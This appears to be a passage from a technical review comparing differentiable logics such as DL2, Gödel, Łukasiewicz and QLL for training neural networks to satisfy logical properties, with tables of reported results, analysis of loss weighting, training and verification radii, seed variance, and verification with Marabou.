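Capucci and colleagues build QLL on linear logic, in which a proof cannot freely copy or discard its assumptions. Every proof in QLL has a numerical validity, whereas in most logics an argument either is a proof or isn't. The provability of a statement is the highest validity among its proofs. They show that removing intermediate lemmas from a proof never lowers its validity, which is the numerical version of a standard test for a new proof system. They also show that provability at finite hardness converges to provability in the hard version of the logic, where "and" and "or" are exact.

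The theorem that matters most for training relates the loss to provability. At a given image $x$,

$$e^{-\text{loss}} \;=\; \text{the provability of the property from the network's scores on } x$$

In the worked example with $p$ at 5, the loss of 1.016 corresponds to a provability of 0.36, and a loss of 0 would correspond to 1. Every reduction in the loss therefore has a logical meaning, whereas DL2's guarantee concerns only a loss of exactly zero. (Anyone implementing QLL should note that one equation in the paper swaps the formulas for "and" and "or". The paper's table and its sample code for Vehicle have them the right way round.)

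Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues prove that the property holds in the ordinary yes-or-no sense exactly when the loss is at most 0, but only at infinite hardness. They trained with finite $p$, and they list the lack of a loss bound for finite hardness as an open problem.

Such a bound is easy to derive for classification robustness at a single image. If any rival digit scores at least as high as the true digit, the sum inside the logarithm is at least 2, so the loss is at least $(\log 2)/p$. With $p = 5$, a loss below $(\log 2)/5 \approx 0.139$ therefore guarantees the right answer on that image.

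A verifier has to cover every image in the cube, but QLL cannot yet express "for every image" over a continuous range. The search for the worst image therefore remains outside the logic, and no theorem guarantees that the search succeeds. Capucci and colleagues plan to add quantifiers that would treat such statements as integrals over the range.

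## Whether the order survives a change of data, network or settings

The table lists the comparisons in which researchers trained networks under all five logics on a property for which the five losses can differ. The 2023 rows come from the research preview by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, the 2024 rows from the first version of their journal paper, the 2025 rows from its revised version, and the 2026 rows from Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues.

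| Year | Property | Measure | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Traffic-sign groups | Unaltered images | Łukasiewicz, 78.4% | Gödel, 74.2% |
| 2023 | Similar classes, Fashion-MNIST | Unaltered images | Łukasiewicz, 97.3% | Yager, 80.2% |
| 2023 | Similar classes, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | Product (squared Reichenbach), 90.7% | DL2, 52.2% |
| 2024 | Traffic-sign groups, radius 0.6 | "Constraint accuracy" | Gödel, 99.4% | Łukasiewicz, 74.5% |
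| 2024 | Object groups, CIFAR-100, radius 0.2 | "Constraint accuracy" | Product, 72.8% (best combined with prediction accuracy) | Łukasiewicz, 14.4% |
| 2024 | Similar classes, CIFAR-10, radius 0.6 | "Constraint accuracy" | Łukasiewicz, 97.4% | Yager, 76.0% |
| 2025 | Traffic-sign groups, radius 16/255 | Attack score | Łukasiewicz, 94.2% | DL2, 88.6% |
| 2025 | Even and odd digits, MNIST | Attack score | Product (Reichenbach), 99.9% | Product (Goguen), 48.3% |
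| 2025 | Similar classes, CIFAR-10, radius 24/255 | Attack score | Łukasiewicz, 97.1% | Product (sigmoidal Reichenbach), 9.5% |
| 2026 | Classification robustness, MNIST | Attack score, own loss | Gödel, 94.7% | DL2, 70.4% |
| 2026 | Classification robustness, MNIST | Verified rate | DL2, 10.4% | All four fuzzy logics, 0% |
| 2026 | Not both, dice | Verified rate | DL2, 13.5% | Yager, 11.8% |
| 2026 | Exactly one, dice | Verified rate | Łukasiewicz, 5.9% | Gödel, 2.9% |

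Every logic comes last at least once, and all except Yager come first at least once. On the traffic-sign rule, Łukasiewicz logic went from first to last and back to first, while Gödel logic went from last to first and then to second. Łukasiewicz logic has the most first places, six out of 13, but they are weak evidence. Five involve no verifier, and in one of those five the network labelled fewer than a fifth of the images correctly. In the sixth, on the dice, it led by a few images.

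The most consistent result is a comparison on standard robustness between DL2's loss and the one loss that all four fuzzy logics share. The shared loss beat DL2's by 1 point on MNIST and 12 on traffic signs in 2024, and beat it again on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in 2025. The two practically tied in a fifth experiment, by Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues. None of these five results comes from a verifier. When Marabou checked networks trained with each loss for strong classification robustness, DL2 had more proofs at most radii.

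### The weight on the logic loss

For the 2023 preview, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan tried 15 weights between 0 and 10 for each logic and dataset, training for the full 200 epochs with each. They kept the weight that gave the best combination of prediction and constraint accuracy. Results rose and fell irregularly as the weight increased, so little could be inferred about the values between those tested. Shorter training runs did not reliably predict the results of longer ones either. The researchers warned that, with a poor weight, an operator that should do badly, such as the Gödel implication, could outperform those that should do best.

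The weight chosen for one task is a poor guide to the weight needed for another. DL2's was 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 7 on traffic signs. The Goguen implication did best on CIFAR-10 with a weight of 10, the highest value tried, so a higher one might have done better. Two of the chosen weights, 1.2 for the Gödel implication and 1.6 for the squared Reichenbach implication, are not among the 15 published values, so some logics seem to have had a finer search than others.

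GradNorm, which replaced this search in 2024, adjusts both weights during training so that they always add up to 2, but it can become unstable when one of the two tasks is too easy. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan saw this on MNIST, where the weight on the logic loss fell below zero, which rewards the network for violating the property, and the constraint accuracy dropped sharply some time later. They recommend stopping training before this happens, but the stopping point then becomes another setting that can favour one logic over another.

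The 2026 study used a fixed ratio, which keeps the gradient of the logic loss half as long as that of the prediction loss. The weight can't turn negative, but late in training a few images can have a large influence. If the search finds violations for only five of the 512 images in a batch, the other 507 contribute nothing to the logic gradient under DL2 or a fuzzy logic. The formula still scales the gradient from those five up to the usual length, whereas with a constant weight their influence would shrink as violations became rarer. The scaling could make results depend more on the seed, though nobody has tested that.

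Using the same ratio for every logic treats them equally, but the ratio may suit some logics better than others. No study seems to have trained the same logic under two of the three balancing methods with everything else fixed, so it is unclear how many of the changes in order come from the balancing.

### Traffic signs at two radii

The 2024 and 2025 versions of the journal paper use the same six groups and limits in their tests of the traffic-sign rule, but very different radii. A talk by Flinkow (2024), *Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning with Logical Constraints in Practice*, gives the full figures for the 2024 version.

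| Logic | Prediction accuracy, 2024 (radius 0.6) | Constraint accuracy, 2024 (radius 0.6) | Attack score, 2025 (radius 0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.73% | 22.15% | 63.61% |
| DL2 | 31.92% | 84.12% | 88.61% |
| Gödel | 34.76% | 99.39% | 93.58% |
| Łukasiewicz | 34.13% | 74.54% | 94.21% |
| Product | 28.00% | 79.76% | 92.77% |
| Yager | 33.44% | 90.06% | 93.08% |

The order changed between the 2024 and 2025 versions, though it is unclear by how much. The 2024 version calls its measure "constraint accuracy" without specifying whether the test images came from an attack or from random sampling. The 2025 version uses that name for the score on random points and reports the attack score separately. If the 2024 figures are attack scores, Łukasiewicz logic moved from last to first and Gödel logic from first to second. If they come from random points, Łukasiewicz logic moved from last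 to second and Gödel logic from first to fourth.

The larger radius may have made the rule incompatible with recognising signs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so at a radius of 0.6 every cube contains the same uniformly grey image. As a picture of a speed-limit sign fades to grey, the network's probability for the speed-limit group changes gradually. The rule forbids every value between 0.02 and 0.98, so a probability that starts above 0.98 has to stay there, and the network must classify the grey image as a speed limit. By the same reasoning, if a warning sign satisfies the rule, the network must also classify that grey image as a warning.

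They can't both be true, so all the images for which the rule really holds must end up in the same group. A network can then satisfy the rule everywhere only by ignoring what kind of sign it sees. This fits the 2024 prediction accuracies of 28 to 35%, compared with about 98% for every logic in 2025. The argument fails if the program rescaled the pixels to a sufficiently wide range before applying the radius. If it holds, the 2024 order partly reflects how strongly each logic pushed the network towards a useless solution.

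The radius can't be the only cause, because the 2024 baseline, which was trained without any logic loss, recognised only 56.73% of the signs. In the same talk, the baseline for a different property on the same dataset reached 94.68%. The 2024 experiments used two learning rates, one ten times the other, and two batch sizes, which may explain the difference. The optimiser, the search for violations and the network also changed between versions. The network went from VGG16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, to a smaller one that can straighten tilted signs.

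On CIFAR-10, Łukasiewicz logic came first on the similar-classes property in both versions, but whether it or DL2 gave higher prediction accuracy depended on the version. In the 2024 version, which used a radius of 0.6, DL2 lowered accuracy the most, from 59.50% to 30.13%, while accuracy with Łukasiewicz logic fell only to 54.34%. In the 2025 version, which used a radius of about 0.09, DL2 was the only logic that raised accuracy, and accuracy with Łukasiewicz logic fell to 18.66%.

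The order also changed between datasets within one version. In 2024, Łukasiewicz logic raised constraint accuracy from 22% to 75% on traffic signs but lowered it from 45% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 rule has the same form but joins 20 groups, such as fish and flowers, instead of six. The Łukasiewicz "and" gives no gradient once the shortfalls of its parts add up to 1. With 20 parts, that takes an average shortfall of only 0.05, compared with 0.17 with six. This could explain why the logic failed to help on CIFAR-100, but not why the network did worse than the baseline. A negative GradNorm weight would explain the drop, but Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan show such a weight only for MNIST.

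*Differentiable Logics for Machine Learning*, a poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan from the same period, presents the 2024 traffic-sign table and concludes that training with any differentiable logic works well. All five logics improved satisfaction of the traffic-sign rule, but they lowered prediction accuracy by 22 to 29 points. The CIFAR-100 result is a clear exception to the poster's conclusion.

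### Training at one radius and verifying at another

DL2 has two sets of verified results for strong classification robustness on MNIST. In the 2025 experiment, with a training radius of 0.4 and a threshold of 3.0, Marabou proved the property at radius 0.1 for 99.8% of the images it settled, or 99.0% of all 500. In the 2026 experiment, with a training radius of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.7, Marabou proved the property at the same radius for 24.2%.

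The two DL2 results differ by 75 points, with the logic, dataset, verifier and time limit unchanged. The largest verified gap between DL2 and any fuzzy logic is 38.6 points, about half that. Even if every timeout in 2026 counted as a success, the two DL2 results would be 46 points apart.

Comparing the results by how the verification radius relates to the training radius removes much of the difference. The rates in the next table are shares of all images checked.

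| Verification radius | 2025, trained at 0.4 | 2026, trained at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 14.6% | 24.2% |
| Half of it | 76.8% | 95.6% |
| A quarter of it | 99.0% | not tested |

This suggests that an engineer who needs proofs at a radius of 0.1 should train at 0.2 or more, and that the training radius may matter more than the choice of logic. Training at a larger radius probably reduces accuracy somewhat. The 2025 DL2 network was 3.4 points less accurate than its baseline, though the 2026 networks matched theirs.

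The radius isn't the whole explanation, however, because the baselines differed too. They trained on the data alone, so neither the training radius nor the threshold could affect their training. At a radius of 0.1, Marabou proved the property for 39% of the images with the 2025 baseline and for 2% with the 2026 baselines, although the 2025 threshold was much higher. Other settings or chance must therefore have caused the difference. The 2025 networks trained for 50 epochs instead of 100 and used larger batches. The property also depends on the general level of the raw scores, which the prediction loss doesn't fix.

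Training at a radius far larger than the verification radius doesn't produce proofs for every logic. In the 2026 experiment on classification robustness, the fuzzy logics had no proofs at the full training radius or at half of it. A large gap between the two radii can also remove the difference between two logics. In the 2025 experiment, DL2 led in proofs at the larger verification radii but not at 0.1.

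### What five seeds can show

Of the studies in the first table, only the one from 2026 reports results over several random seeds, and its standard deviations show how much can depend on a single seed. If one of five networks has a high rate and the others have zero, the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, times the mean, which is the highest ratio possible for five non-negative numbers.

DL2 scores 10.4 ± 21.6% for classification robustness on MNIST, a standard deviation 2.08 times the mean. Five networks with rates of 49, 1, 1, 1 and 0% would give exactly these figures. One network also accounts for most of DL2's average on Fashion-MNIST at half the training radius, where 6.2 ± 13.3% is consistent with one network at 30%, one at 1% and three at 0%.

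DL2's lead on MNIST at half the radius is better supported, even though 38.6 ± 40.9% looks just as noisy. The five DL2 networks' rates add up to 193%, so at least two networks had proofs. If only two did, the standard deviation would be above 50 instead of 40.9, so at least three had proofs. None of the 20 networks trained with fuzzy logics had any. If the logic made no difference, the chance that every network with proofs was trained with DL2 would be below 1%.

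The dice results can't support any such conclusion. The five logics' averages on "not both" span only 1.7 points, while the typical standard deviation is 12. If the runs are independent, it would take about 400 seeds per logic to reduce the standard error of the difference between two logics to half that span.

### Networks and verifiers

All the proofs used to compare these logics come from one verifier, Marabou. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, a case study by Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), is the only attempt with other verifiers, and it produced no usable proofs.

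| Year | Network | Logics | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Road images: two convolutional layers with max-pooling, then 256 and 128 units; about 234,000 weights | Gödel | α,β-CROWN, NNV, ERAN, nnenum, BaB, Reluplex |
| 2025 | MNIST: convolutional layers with 4 and 8 filters, then 16 units | DL2 and the shared fuzzy loss | Marabou, 30 seconds |
| 2025 | Glider controllers with differing structures | DL2 and Gödel | Marabou |
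| 2026 | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST: convolutional layers with 4 and 8 filters, then one hidden layer | All five on one property, DL2 alone on the rest | Marabou, 30 seconds |
| 2026 | Dice: the same design with colour input and six outputs | All five | Marabou, 30 seconds |

Bukhari and colleagues trained a network to find the centre of a toy road in camera images, for a small robot to follow. They trained one version on 385 labelled images alone and another with a Gödel loss for standard robustness. They chose Gödel logic for its strong gradients and because earlier results suggested that the choice of logic had no major impact, though the 25-point spread on traffic signs from the same year suggests that it can have one.

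Most of the failures came from the tools. α,β-CROWN, the winner of several verification competitions, would have needed changes to handle a network that outputs coordinates instead of a class. BaB and Reluplex didn't support parts of the network, nnenum stopped with an error, and ERAN returned "unknown". NNV computed bounds on the outputs, but they were too wide to be useful. When each pixel could change by 0.001, the bounds on the horizontal position were 9 to 107 for the network trained on data alone and 8 to 107 for the one trained with the Gödel loss, in an image 112 pixels wide. These bounds are outer estimates, so the actual predictions may vary less.

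These obstacles shouldn't prevent someone from checking the 2026 MNIST networks with α,β-CROWN, which was built for properties like classification robustness. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues chose Marabou because it accepts a wider range of properties than some other verifiers, and they have published their code. If Marabou's answers are correct, a second verifier could only resolve the cases where Marabou timed out. On MNIST, that couldn't change DL2's lead, since the fuzzy logics have too few timeouts to catch up at either radius. On the dice property "exactly one", resolving the timeouts could put any of the five logics first.

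The more important missing test is on a larger network. The five logics have verified results for only one basic network design, and nobody seems to have trained them on two network sizes with the other settings fixed. More units could help the fuzzy logics by making it easier to fit both the data and the property, but they would also give Marabou more cases to check within its 30-second limit. Groups with overlapping authors produced every verified comparison in the table, and nobody seems to have replicated them independently.
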